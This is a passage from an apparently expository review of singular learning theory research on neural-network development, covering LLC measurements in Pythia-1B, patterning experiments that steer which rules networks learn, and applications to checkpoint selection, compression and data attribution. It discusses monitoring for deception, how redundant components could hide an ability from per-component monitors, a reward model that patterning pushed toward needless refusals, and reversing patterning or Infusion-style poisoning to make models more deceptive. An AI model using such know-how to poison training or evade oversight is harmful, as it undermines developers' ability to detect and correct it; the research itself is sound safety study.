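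Standard influence methods assume that this relationship stays fixed during training. Lee and colleagues argued that it should change at a phase transition. Suppose the posterior is divided between an old solution, with probability p, and a new one, with probability 1 − p. The covariance then includes the extra term

p(1 − p) · Dᵢ · Dⱼ

where Dᵢ is the difference between the two solutions' average losses on example i. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally probable but only about 0.01 when one of them has 99 percent of the probability. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially for examples that the two solutions handle very differently. It can also change sign.

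Both effects appeared in a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example of a dog helped it learn about a sparrow. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the same example made learning about the sparrow harder. Retraining the network without the dog example produced a similar pattern.

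In Pythia language models, Lee and colleagues found that influence between tokens with structural roles, such as brackets and repeated sequences, changed suddenly at times that matched known developmental stages. They were checking against known development, not searching for something new. Unlike a change in the LLC, however, an influence peak also identifies the examples involved, which gives investigators somewhere to start.

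The same information could help a capabilities team. In the small network, briefly removing an example had the largest effect when that example's influence peaked. An engineer who could find such periods in a large model might schedule training data to speed up learning.

### A test in a model with a billion parameters

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, published the most demanding test of these measurements, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They examined Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints its developers had released. The model has 144 components, made up of 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which are blocks that process each token's representation separately. The team used generative AI to help write the software and organize the experiments, which is one sign that applying SLT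 no longer depends on the handful of specialists Murfet described in 2024.

Earlier studies of large models had no independently identified mechanism to compare with the LLC. Ji and colleagues chose a task where they could find one, completing nested strings of brackets such as ( [ ] ). A simple algorithm solves it by keeping a stack, a list that gains an entry at each opening bracket and loses the latest entry at each closing bracket, so the researchers knew what a network following this algorithm would need to track at every point.

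They identified the circuit by intervening on the model, without any measurement from SLT. First they switched off each component in turn. Then they restored components to a disabled model until it had recovered 80 percent of its original preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one. They used further tests to assign 26 components to five steps: encoding the token, updating the stack, reading which type of bracket is needed, choosing the matching closer, and shaping the final prediction.

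To check this account, the researchers removed the part of the network's activity that appeared to represent the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 percent to 14.8 percent. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58 and 63 percent. The model is not especially good at the task even when intact, partly because it often predicts another opening bracket, which is usually also legal.

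The geometry was harder to measure. The LLC describes the immediate surroundings of the trained weights, so weights sampled to estimate it should make nearly the same predictions as the trained ones. Ji and colleagues ran the usual sampling procedure with standard settings, and none of the 48 chains ended in that region. Even with the smaller step size, a typical chain moved the weights by about three times their usual magnitude. At that step size, the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 test conditions, though a true LLC cannot be negative. Sampling had in effect trained the model further on the small test batch, which lowered its loss.

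When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to keep the samples in the region, the data had almost no effect on them. Ji and colleagues therefore used small random changes to the weights and excluded any that altered the predictions too much. Other researchers used different data and settings, so these tests do not invalidate every earlier estimate, but they give anyone who reports an LLC for a large model reason to check how far the samples moved.

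### Whether the LLC adds anything to curvature

Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Ji and colleagues used a standard form of it, the Fisher information, which treats the loss as a parabola in every direction. If that were exactly right, the LLC estimate would be

½ · Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ)

where μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, and s is a sensitivity setting that combines the inverse temperature with the size of the changes to the weights. Each steep direction adds nearly one half and each flat one adds almost nothing.

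Suppose there are three directions, with curvatures of 1, 0.001 and 0.000001. At s = 1,000 they contribute 0.50, 0.25 and almost zero, for a total of 0.75. At s = 1,000,000 the total is 1.25, because the flattest direction now contributes too. If a network had a wide gap in curvature between its steep and flat directions, the total would stay nearly constant over a large range of s, and one could read an LLC from it.

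Pythia-1B has no such gap. As s rose from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the estimate kept growing roughly as s to the power 0.6, so the hundredfold increase in s multiplied it by about 16. This agrees with Vaintrob's objection that real networks lack a clean division between large and small effects. Over this range, the estimate depends on the choice of s as well as on the network.

The LLC also added almost nothing to curvature as long as the predictions stayed nearly the same. At s = 10,000, effects beyond the parabola typically made up about 0.03 percent of the estimate. At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by LLC estimate gave almost the same order as ranking them by total curvature, with a rank correlation of 0.997. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings agree exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

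Two other results complicate this conclusion. Hoogland and colleagues had found that common summaries of curvature missed stage boundaries that the LLC revealed in their regression model, so the conclusion may depend on the model or on how one summarizes curvature. And in Pythia-1B, estimates from the usual sampling procedure tracked the formation of an internal feature that curvature missed, the distance back to the last unmatched bracket, even though the samples left the valid region. The correlation was 0.46 after adjustment for other trends, and no measurement within the region tracked this feature. But the estimates followed only the broad trend, and the correlation for changes between neighboring checkpoints was 0.02.

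### What the billion-parameter results mean for monitoring

Ji and colleagues write that monitoring requires measurements that signal when and where a mechanism forms. They compared the geometry of each component with the effect of switching it off. At the end of training, the rank correlation between the LLC estimate and this effect was 0.64 for the artificial bracket strings and 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit.

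The natural text had only 177 test positions, compared with 5,493 for the artificial strings. The result also depended on how the researchers scaled their changes to the weights. When they used the same absolute scale for every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. This is encouraging, but an overseer would have to choose a scaling method without a known circuit to show which one worked better.

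Changes over time were harder to interpret. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of switching it off. But when the researchers replaced each component's effect with the median effect across the model, the correlation was still 0.50. Curvature therefore mostly tracked a trend shared by the whole network, so it is of little use for identifying which component is changing.

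At high values of s, the LLC estimate, which approximately counts the directions that the data constrain, was more specific to each component. Changes in the estimate correlated at 0.47 with changes in the effects of components outside the bracket circuit, but at only 0.09 for components inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that components in the circuit became more important by acting more strongly along directions that were already constrained, which does not raise the count. A monitor based on this count could miss a dangerous mechanism that was growing stronger.

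A simpler measurement tracked individual components much better, with a correlation of 0.97. It measures how much the model's predictions change when a component's output is slightly increased or decreased. The high correlation is not surprising, because this is close to a mild version of switching the component off. The measurement also does not require SLT.

Locating a change was difficult too. The total curvature of most components rose late in training. When the researchers combined weights from different checkpoints, they found that changes earlier in the network accounted for this rise. Changes in the components' own weights would typically have lowered the curvature. An overseer who saw the curvature of one component rise might therefore inspect the wrong part of the model.

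Redundancy among the heads caused another problem. At step 32,000, switching off all eight heads in the first layer lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80 on its internal scoring scale. Switching them off one at a time lowered it by a total of only 0.08, because the remaining heads could compensate. Over training, the sum of the eight heads' curvatures followed the individual effects but not the joint effect. If a dangerous ability were spread across components in this way, examining the components one by one could make the ability look unimportant.

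Measuring pairs of components together recovered a little of this information. A measure of how each component changes the network's response to the other was correlated with how far their joint effect departed from the sum of their separate effects. The correlation was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for control pairs. This signal goes beyond ordinary curvature, but it is weak, and the 144 components form 10,296 pairs.

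Ji and colleagues conclude that developmental measurements can reveal something about mechanisms if the samples stay where predictions are preserved, and that different measurements suit different questions. They do not claim to have built a monitor, and their evidence comes from one model and one artificial task. The study suggests that monitoring at this scale is possible in principle, but it weakens the case for monitoring with the LLC, because simpler measurements worked as well or better.

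### Known structures, new structures and dangerous ones

These seven studies examined harmless abilities such as matching brackets, counting spaces and copying repeated text. None tried to detect deception, a harmful goal or any similar structure before it showed in the model's behavior, and none happened to detect one.

In the table, a finding is prospective if the measurement led researchers to something they had not already identified, and retrospective if the measurement matched something they already knew. Even the prospective findings came from analysis of saved models, so none of them shows that an overseer could have raised an alarm during training.

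| Finding | Study | Model | Prospective or retrospective | Harmless or dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit forms in stages | Hoogland and colleagues | 3 million parameters | Retrospective | Harmless |
| Predictions worsen for unusually large inputs | Hoogland and colleagues | 50,000 parameters | Prospective, though behavioral tests identified the fault | Harmless |
| Types of attention head have distinct LLC curves | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 3 million parameters | Retrospective | Harmless |
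| One induction head specializes in code; multigram circuit | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 3 million parameters | Prospective | Harmless |
| Susceptibilities pick out the induction circuit | Baker and colleagues | 3 million parameters | Retrospective | Harmless |
| Structure that appears to count spaces | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 3 million parameters | Prospective, mechanism unexplained | Harmless |
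| Responses to hundreds of text patterns | *Towards Spectroscopy* | 14 million parameters | Prospective | Harmless |
| Influence between tokens changes at known stages | Lee and colleagues | Pythia models | Retrospective | Harmless |
| Geometry partly matches a bracket circuit | Ji and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | Retrospective | Harmless |

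## Experiments that change what a network learns by changing its data

Researchers can also use susceptibilities to choose training data. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet tested this method, called patterning, on two small networks. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether a tool for reading a network's structure can also be used to train it, and so of how much monitoring a network for danger differs from optimizing its performance.

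### From reading to writing

Suppose researchers track several properties of a network's structure, such as how tightly the data constrain each attention head, and can make training count some kinds of data more heavily than others. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix, χ, with one row for each property and one column for each kind of data. Baker and colleagues describe a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. For small changes in the data the effects add up, so, leaving out a constant,

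dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in emphasis on each kind of data and dμ lists the resulting changes in structure. An observer who knows dh can predict dμ. In patterning, a researcher chooses dμ and solves for dh.

There are usually far more kinds of data than properties, so many different changes in the data would have the same effect. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squares. The smallest change cannot contain any part that leaves every property unaffected, since dropping that part would shrink the change without altering the result. It must therefore be a combination of the rows of χ, or dh = χᵀa for some list of numbers a. Substituting this into the first equation gives χχᵀa = dμ. If no row of χ is a combination of the others, one can solve for a, and

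dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ = χ† dμ

The change in the data equals χ†, the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of the susceptibility matrix χ, times the desired change in structure. The pseudoinverse extends the ordinary inverse to matrices that are not square.

With two structures and two kinds of data, χ† is the ordinary inverse. The susceptibilities in this example are invented. A higher property value means a more developed structure.

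| | Repeated sequences | Computer code |
|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | 3 | 1 |
| Bracket circuit | 1 | 2 |

To strengthen the induction circuit by 1 and leave the bracket circuit alone, the changes in emphasis on repeated sequences (a) and on code (b) must satisfy 3a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 0. The solution is a = 0.4 and b = −0.2, so if everything counted once to begin with, training should now count repeated sequences 1.4 times and code 0.8 times. Weakening the circuit by 1 instead reverses the signs of a and b, so training should count repeated sequences 0.6 times and code 1.2 times. The calculation is the same whether a structure is dangerous or useful, so anyone who can calculate how to suppress a structure can also calculate how to promote it.

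Patterning gets harder when two structures depend on nearly the same data. Suppose the bracket circuit's susceptibilities were 3 and 1.1. To weaken only the induction circuit, a developer would need a = −3.67 and b = 10. Repeated sequences would then count −2.67 times, which means training the network to predict them badly. Small errors in the susceptibilities also matter more. If the 1.1 should have been 1.2, the correct values are a = −2 and b = 5. A developer who wanted to remove a dangerous ability but keep a closely related useful one could run into both problems.

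*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) calls the pseudoinverse a "linearized solution" because it treats the network's response as proportional to the change in the data. This approximation is accurate for very small changes, but the changes in the experiments were large, so the equation could suggest a direction but not guarantee the result.

### Promoting and suppressing the induction circuit

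Wang and Murfet first used the 3-million-parameter language model from the earlier studies. Baker and colleagues had found a pattern in its susceptibilities that contrasts the induction circuit with the other heads, and there is a corresponding pattern in the data. When the target matches the susceptibility pattern, the equation reduces to changing the emphasis on each token according to how strongly the token shows the data pattern.

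Wang and Murfet gave each token a score based on its susceptibilities in all 16 heads. Most tokens with strongly negative scores continued a repeated sequence, for example the later parts of a rare biological term when it appeared a second time. In the training loss, tokens scoring below −2 had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting, and tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1. The weight changed gradually between those scores, so at the highest setting a token scoring −1 had a weight of 2.5. They trained four new models at each setting, for up to about 20,000 steps.

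| Weight on strongly negative tokens | Induction circuit | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely prevented | Highest |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two | Lowest |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger | In between |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often with three induction heads | In between |

The researchers used the same scores both to prevent a structure from forming and to make it form earlier. Murfet had warned in 2023 that a better theory might help people give smaller systems abilities such as in-context learning. Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, so making them form earlier is a small-scale version of what he described.

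However, it did not produce a better model. Wang and Murfet compared the loss of one model from each setting on the original text, and the model with ordinary training did best. Most of the others began to fall behind around the time the circuit normally forms, and the model with a weight of 4 fell behind even sooner. This is expected because training with altered weights no longer minimizes the ordinary loss. Giving repeated sequences more weight reduces the training pressure to learn everything else.

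An engineer would probably emphasize these tokens only until the circuit formed, then return to ordinary data. Wang and Murfet suggest something similar to save compute. They expect that once training has pushed a network far enough toward a structure, the original data may be enough to complete it. They did not test this, so the experiment shows that patterning can speed up the formation of a useful circuit, but not whether it can speed up useful learning overall.

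Suppression had side effects too. At a weight of 0, the model's susceptibility to repeated sequences almost vanished, but its responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat. This model had the highest loss, as expected when training ignores a common pattern. Preventing a dangerous ability this way might also make a model less useful, which would give developers a commercial reason not to do it.

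The reading tool measured the circuit's strength only roughly. In the first model from each setting, the pattern associated with the circuit accounted for 0.98 percent of the variation in susceptibilities at a weight of 0, 2.96 percent at a weight of 1, and only 2.16 percent at a weight of 4, even though induction heads scored higher on a standard behavioral test at a weight of 4. An overseer could have used this figure to tell that the circuit was missing, but not to rank the other models by its strength.

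The experiment also didn't require a method as elaborate as susceptibilities. A developer who already knew what induction heads do could have found most of the tokens with a text search, because the tokens with strongly negative scores closely match a simple definition of repeated sequences.

Two further experiments did rely on manual changes. Wang and Murfet tried to remove the "spacing fin", the structure that appears to count spaces, by replacing each run of spaces in the training text with a single space. In the new model, the tokens that had made up the fin were scattered. The researchers also tried to grow a similar structure for brackets by giving each closing curly bracket a 50 percent chance of becoming a run of up to 50. A new fin appeared, and the model's loss on the original text was almost the same as before. This result supports the advocates' view that two models with similar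 scores can differ internally, but it also means that someone could add an unwanted structure without much change in the loss.

### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The other main experiment is closer to the alignment problem, because two solutions fit the training data equally well. It uses networks from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of 270 small transformers trained to say whether a string of brackets is valid. A network can do this by checking how the brackets nest or by counting them. The training data contain no strings for which the two rules give different results, such as "))((".

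Li and colleagues used these missing strings as a test. A network scored 1 if it rejected all of them, as the nesting rule requires, and 0 if it accepted all of them. All 270 networks did almost perfectly on ordinary data, but most scored close to either 0 or 1 on the test. The rule a network learned also depended on its number of layers and on weight decay, a common setting that discourages large weights. Networks with a single layer never learned to check nesting. Weight decay made counting more likely in networks with one or three layers and nesting more likely in networks with two.

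Since both rules have the same loss, SLT predicts that the posterior will favor the rule with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to steer training by raising the LLC of the rule they did not want. With two rules, the pseudoinverse equation takes a simple form. If the rules' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and similar in overall size, the best change in emphasis on each string is proportional to

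χ_counting − χ_nesting

To favor nesting, one adds strings that make counting more complex without doing the same to nesting. To favor counting, one does the reverse.

The researchers measured 1,024 strings in 30 of the existing networks and looked for strings whose measurements differed greatly between the three networks that scored highest on the test and the three that scored lowest. They found two recognizable kinds. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))", and seemed to make nesting more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two too many of one kind of bracket and tend to close brackets before opening them. They seemed to make counting more complex. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding more of them does not give a network direct evidence about which rule to use.

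Wang and Murfet made two altered datasets. In each, they replaced many invalid strings with invalid strings of one particular kind. They measured how the new data changed the LLCs of 15 existing networks and then trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on LLCs | Mean accuracy of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
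| More almost-nested strings | Make nesting more complex | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Make counting more complex | Fell for both, but much more for nesting | 0.497 |

With the almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. This is strong evidence that researchers can use measurements of existing networks to control how new ones generalize.

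The almost-equal strings also moved training in the intended direction, but nobody had predicted the reason: they made nesting easier instead of making counting harder. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation. A developer who checked only the final networks would have concluded that the theory had worked. In another task, an error like this could push training toward the wrong rule. Measuring the LLCs before training any new networks, as Wang and Murfet did, can catch such an error with relatively little compute.

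The researchers could reliably make networks learn to count, but they only raised the mean score for the nesting rule from about 0.3 to 0.5. Wang and Murfet attribute the difference to rarity. Among 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 are almost equal, and adding examples of a rarer kind has more effect. If that is right, the nesting rule was not inherently harder to promote. But if nesting stands for what developers intend and counting for a shortcut, the method would give little assurance to a developer who needs to be confident that the shortcut will not form, because many networks still learned to count.

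Training on the original data produced some networks of each type, which is hard to reconcile with a purely Bayesian account. With 200,000 examples and equal losses, a difference of 1 between the two rules' LLCs should make the simpler rule about 200,000 times as likely as the other. Almost every network should therefore learn the simpler rule, unless the LLCs are nearly identical. The LLC seems to influence which solution gradient descent finds, but much less than it would influence an ideal Bayesian learner.

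For safety, the most important limitation is how the researchers chose their strings. They needed networks that had already learned each rule, which they identified using the test that distinguishes the rules. An overseer worried about deception would likewise need honest and deceptive models and a reliable test to tell them apart. Someone with such a test could often use it more directly, for instance by adding the distinguishing cases to the training data with the right labels. Patterning would be more useful when developers can produce a few known examples of a fault but cannot write enough training data to correct it.

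### What it costs

Training the small language model took about 15 million forward passes, each of which processes one sample of text. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. Even then, the researchers scored only enough text for about 4,000 training steps and had to repeat it.

No engineer would do 500 training runs to make one run more efficient, and developers of a large model would be unlikely to do that many for safety either.

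Wang and Murfet expect measurement to need less compute relative to training as models grow. When developers use compute optimally, training compute grows with the square of model size, while the compute needed to measure a fixed amount of data in a fixed number of components grows only in proportion to model size. A model 1,000 times larger would take a million times more compute to train and a thousand times more to measure. But training compute grows this fast partly because larger models use more data. If researchers have to score all of that data, as they had to in the induction experiment, measurement compute also grows with the square of model size, and the ratio does not improve.

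Researchers have proposed reducing the computation that patterning requires by training a second model to predict susceptibilities, or by changing the data only during short critical periods. This computation now limits patterning's use for both safety and capabilities, so either method would help engineers improve capabilities as well as help overseers make models safer.

### Whether this differs from ordinary data curation

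Developers already select and reweight training data to get better models. *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for adjusting data during training, describes a method that speeds up learning and improves overall performance by giving more weight to examples with a higher loss. Wang and Murfet distinguish patterning from ordinary data curation by its goal, which is to control which mechanisms form inside the network rather than to lower the loss or raise a benchmark score.

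The distinction describes their bracket experiment well. All the networks performed almost perfectly on ordinary data, so measuring only that performance would have given no basis for choosing one rule over the other. But the distinction depends on which property a researcher chooses to change, and the equation works for any measurable property. If an engineer chooses benchmark loss, patterning becomes a form of data curation for performance.

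Resolution's researchers have since done something close to this in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which applied the method to a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. A reward model scores an AI assistant's responses, and developers use the scores to train the assistant. Many reward models give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, partly because people's recorded preferences tend to favor such answers. An assistant trained with such a model may learn to pad its answers.

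The researchers measured this bias with the RM-Bench benchmark. In its easy comparisons, the better answer is longer or more formatted, while in its hard ones the worse answer has these features. They aimed to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on hard ones. They measured susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs of responses, calculated a weight for each pair, and retrained the reward model.

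| Measure | Ordinary training | After patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard comparisons | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Easy comparisons | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4% | 76.0% |

Patterning greatly reduced the bias but did not make the reward model more accurate overall. A more detailed target, with separate goals for subjects such as math and code, raised the overall RM-Bench score by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is an entirely independent test.

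They write that one can read this work as "influence-based data curation", though it averages over many nearby settings of the network's weights, while most influence methods use a single setting. In January, Wang and Murfet had said that patterning differs from influence methods because it focuses on the inside of the network. By September they were targeting losses on a benchmark, and the procedure did not identify any circuit or head. The method now looks much more like a general way to use data to get the results one wants, which is useful for both safety and capabilities.

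It is less clear that patterning is better than other methods. SteerRM, which suppresses features related to formatting while a reward model is running and requires no training, raised another model's score on hard comparisons by up to 13.2 points, close to the 14.2 points from patterning. Curation on a much larger scale has done better still, with a reward model of similar size reaching 93.5 percent on hard comparisons after training with a set of 40 million preference pairs. Patterning needs no new data, but a company that can afford to collect more has little reason to choose it.

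Wang and colleagues made this experiment more convincing than the earlier ones in one respect, by comparing patterning with a simple rule that gave less weight to pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. The rule raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 30 points, but it lowered accuracy on easy ones by 41 points and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4. They tried only one version of the rule, in a single run, but the susceptibilities seem to contain useful information beyond length.

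The researchers also traced a serious side effect to its source. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, which a model should answer. On the easy comparisons involving these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The researchers found 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a full answer and the rejected one a short refusal. Patterning had sharply reduced the average weight of these pairs and made 27 percent of the weights negative. The training procedure handled negative weights by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, so it was teaching the model to prefer some refusals. When the researchers reset the weights of all 2,112 pairs to 1, accuracy recovered to 83 percent, and the improvement on hard comparisons remained.

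This kind of tracing could help safety researchers, because it connects a fault in behavior to particular examples they can read. But the benchmark had already revealed the fault. Without a test for needless refusals, the researchers would have seen only that the reward model was less biased, and might have used it.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The resulting weights also worked in other models of the same family, improving accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points with 27 billion. In Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points. If this pattern holds more widely, developers could greatly reduce the cost by taking the measurements once on a small model and using the weights in much larger ones, whatever their purpose.

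### Preventing dangerous structure

Wang and Murfet describe several possible future uses in alignment. An agent rewarded for finding cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze may learn to go to the corner, because that rule is simpler than recognizing the cheese. Training might similarly favor seeking resources or control, because this helps in so many environments that a network may be able to represent it simply. Developers could try to make such solutions more complex, as in the bracket experiment. They could also set a constraint, for example that no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data.

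This last proposal could remove too much. The language model that never trained on repeated sequences failed to learn how they work, rather than learning to restrain its use of them. A model that did not respond to deception in text might likewise be unable to recognize it, which would make it worse at reviewing the work of other AI systems or resisting manipulation. Developers want a model that understands deception but does not practice it. To use patterning for this, they would need a property that distinguishes understanding deception from practicing it.

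Preventing a structure from forming may also require altering the data for longer than making it form early does. Ordinary training tends to build structures that help predict the data, so a brief change to the data may be enough to speed one up. To prevent one, developers might have to keep the data altered for the whole run, and the structure could still form when someone later trains the model on other text. This would make patterning easier to use for capabilities than for safety. The disadvantage should be smaller when a dangerous structure is only one of several equally good solutions, as counting was in the bracket task, because training is then less likely to return to it.

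A larger network might also find another way to do the same thing. In Pythia-1B, attention heads could compensate when researchers switched off a neighboring head. A network has far more opportunity to adapt during training, so blocking one mechanism for deception could lead it to develop another that the chosen measurements do not cover. A model with two layers and 3 million parameters has little room for such alternatives, so its failure to rebuild the induction circuit is weak evidence of what a frontier model would do.

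Being able to reverse the target also creates a risk of deliberate misuse. Wang and colleagues cite a related method called Infusion, presented as a data-poisoning attack, which makes small edits to a fraction of the training documents to produce a chosen behavior in the retrained model. Someone who could calculate which examples keep a model from responding to deception could change the sign and look for examples that make it more deceptive. They would need access only to the data.

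## Whether the work has been used to train stronger models

In the patterning experiments, researchers used measurements from singular learning theory to change what a network learned. But there is no public record of a developer using the LLC, susceptibilities or Bayesian influence functions to make a commercial model stronger or cheaper to train. The closest evidence is a few studies of problems that training engineers face, such as which checkpoint to fine-tune, how far to compress a model and which examples to train on.

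### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers usually train a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it for narrower tasks, which they may not know in advance. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2024) proposes a way to choose which saved copy of the network, or checkpoint, to fine-tune. Munn and Wei recommend the one with the lowest free energy, which they estimate from the original training data alone. Michael Munn works at Google Research, and Susan Wei belonged to the Melbourne group that first asked what SLT could help explain about deep learning.

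This criterion can favor a checkpoint with a higher loss. Suppose checkpoint A has the lower loss and checkpoint B the lower LLC. The criterion favors B when

m / log m < (λ_A − λ_B) / (M · (L_B − L_A))

where m is the number of fine-tuning examples and M, which is at least 1, measures how much the new data differ from the old. When M is 1, this is the same inequality that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues used to show how learning could settle on a misaligned shortcut. They saw a danger in the preference for simple solutions, while Munn and Wei use it to find models that adapt well.

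Munn and Wei tested the idea on ResNet-18, which they trained to recognize 64 classes of small images and then fine-tuned on 20 new classes. Before fine-tuning, they measured free energy and two alternatives, and they later compared each with the resulting accuracy. Free energy predicted accuracy better than both alternatives, but by a wide margin only when data were scarce. With plenty of new data, its correlation with accuracy was −0.82, against −0.77 for the better alternative. The correlations are negative because lower values went with higher accuracy. When each task had only 25 training examples, the correlations were −0.89 and −0.44.

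It is less clear that this would save an engineer anything. Each fine-tuning run took only 100 steps, so someone who already has the new data can try every checkpoint. The method is more useful to people who do not have the data yet, but Munn and Wei acknowledge that the estimate is hard to compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. They suggest looking instead for ways to lower the free energy during training that take little compute. In their experiments, these were larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum, which engineers already adjust.

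### Compressing a model

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected the LLC to how much storage a model needs. Quantization shrinks a model by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. A solution with a low LLC has more slack, so it should tolerate coarser rounding. Leaving out smaller terms, the number of bits needed per weight is

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

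where d is the number of weights and ε is the acceptable increase in loss. If ε is 1/256, a regular model, with λ = d/2, needs 4 bits per weight. A singular model with λ = d/8 needs only 1.

The researchers, from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, looked for this relationship in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

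Urdshals and colleagues tested a correlation and did not offer a better way to compress models. The 0.5 rise in loss they allowed is also large, since it lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 39 percent, although they saw similar results at other tolerances. Engineers can find out how far a model will compress by rounding its weights and measuring the loss, which takes less computation than estimating the LLC. If LLC estimates become more accurate, engineers might be able to use them to see how close existing methods are to the theoretical limit.

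The study was useful to advocates mainly as a check on the LLC, because its exact values for large transformers are unknown. The check is not very demanding. Rounding and the sampling procedure used to estimate the LLC both disturb the weights, so their results should be related. Ordinary curvature might predict compressibility just as well, since Ji and colleagues found that it ranked the components of Pythia-1B almost exactly as the LLC did.

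### Finding influential training data

A measurement that shows which examples shape a model could help engineers choose better training data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares one such measurement, the Bayesian influence function, with EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical influence function. Computing the classical function exactly would require inverting an enormous matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, a step the Bayesian version avoids.

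To test accuracy, the researchers retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and checked how well each method had predicted the resulting losses. The two methods were about equally accurate, though the Bayesian one did slightly better on small datasets. EK-FAC was about five times faster. On Pythia-14M, the Bayesian method was less accurate. On the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster, but Kreer and colleagues did not test accuracy there because the retraining would have required too much computation.

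That speed advantage comes from a comparison of 400 training sequences with 18 queries. EK-FAC requires a lot of initial computation, which is hard to justify for such a small comparison, while the computation the Bayesian method requires grows with the amount of data. Kreer and colleagues took about 2,000 samples of the weights, and each sample requires a forward pass over every training example. Training on an example once takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so scoring a whole dataset this way would take more than 600 times as much computation as training on it once. They recommend their method for small numbers of queries or for tracing influence between individual tokens. These uses are more typical of investigating a particular behavior than of selecting data for a large training run.

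Developers who find influential examples also need to know how to use them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC on four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of these examples, or deleting them, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples reliably changed the behavior, both toward declining and away from it, and had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen examples.

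This is a reason for caution because Patterning relies on reweighting. However, Luo and colleagues tested a different way of choosing the weights, and reweighting did reduce the bias of Resolution's reward model.

### Explaining delayed generalization

Grokking interests capabilities researchers because the delay before a network generalizes uses a lot of computation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies it in two-layer networks that learned modular addition. The paper proposes that training first reaches a memorizing solution with a high LLC and later moves to a generalizing solution with a lower one.

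Their measurements fit this account. In 100 training runs, the LLC estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on unseen examples climbed sharply. But a standard measure of total curvature also peaked before the networks generalized, and it diverged from the LLC only after accuracy had leveled off. An engineer could also have seen the change directly by testing the network on held-out examples.

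The exact formulas provide weaker support. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, the LLC is at most pK/2 for the memorizing solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalizing one. With the main experiment's settings of p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, so the generalizing solution has the higher value. The comparison is unfair because only the memorizing formula treats the first layer's weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues also note that a trained network may have a lower LLC than the second formula gives. Still, the formulas do not show that grokking is a move to a lower LLC, and the main experiments did not make training faster.

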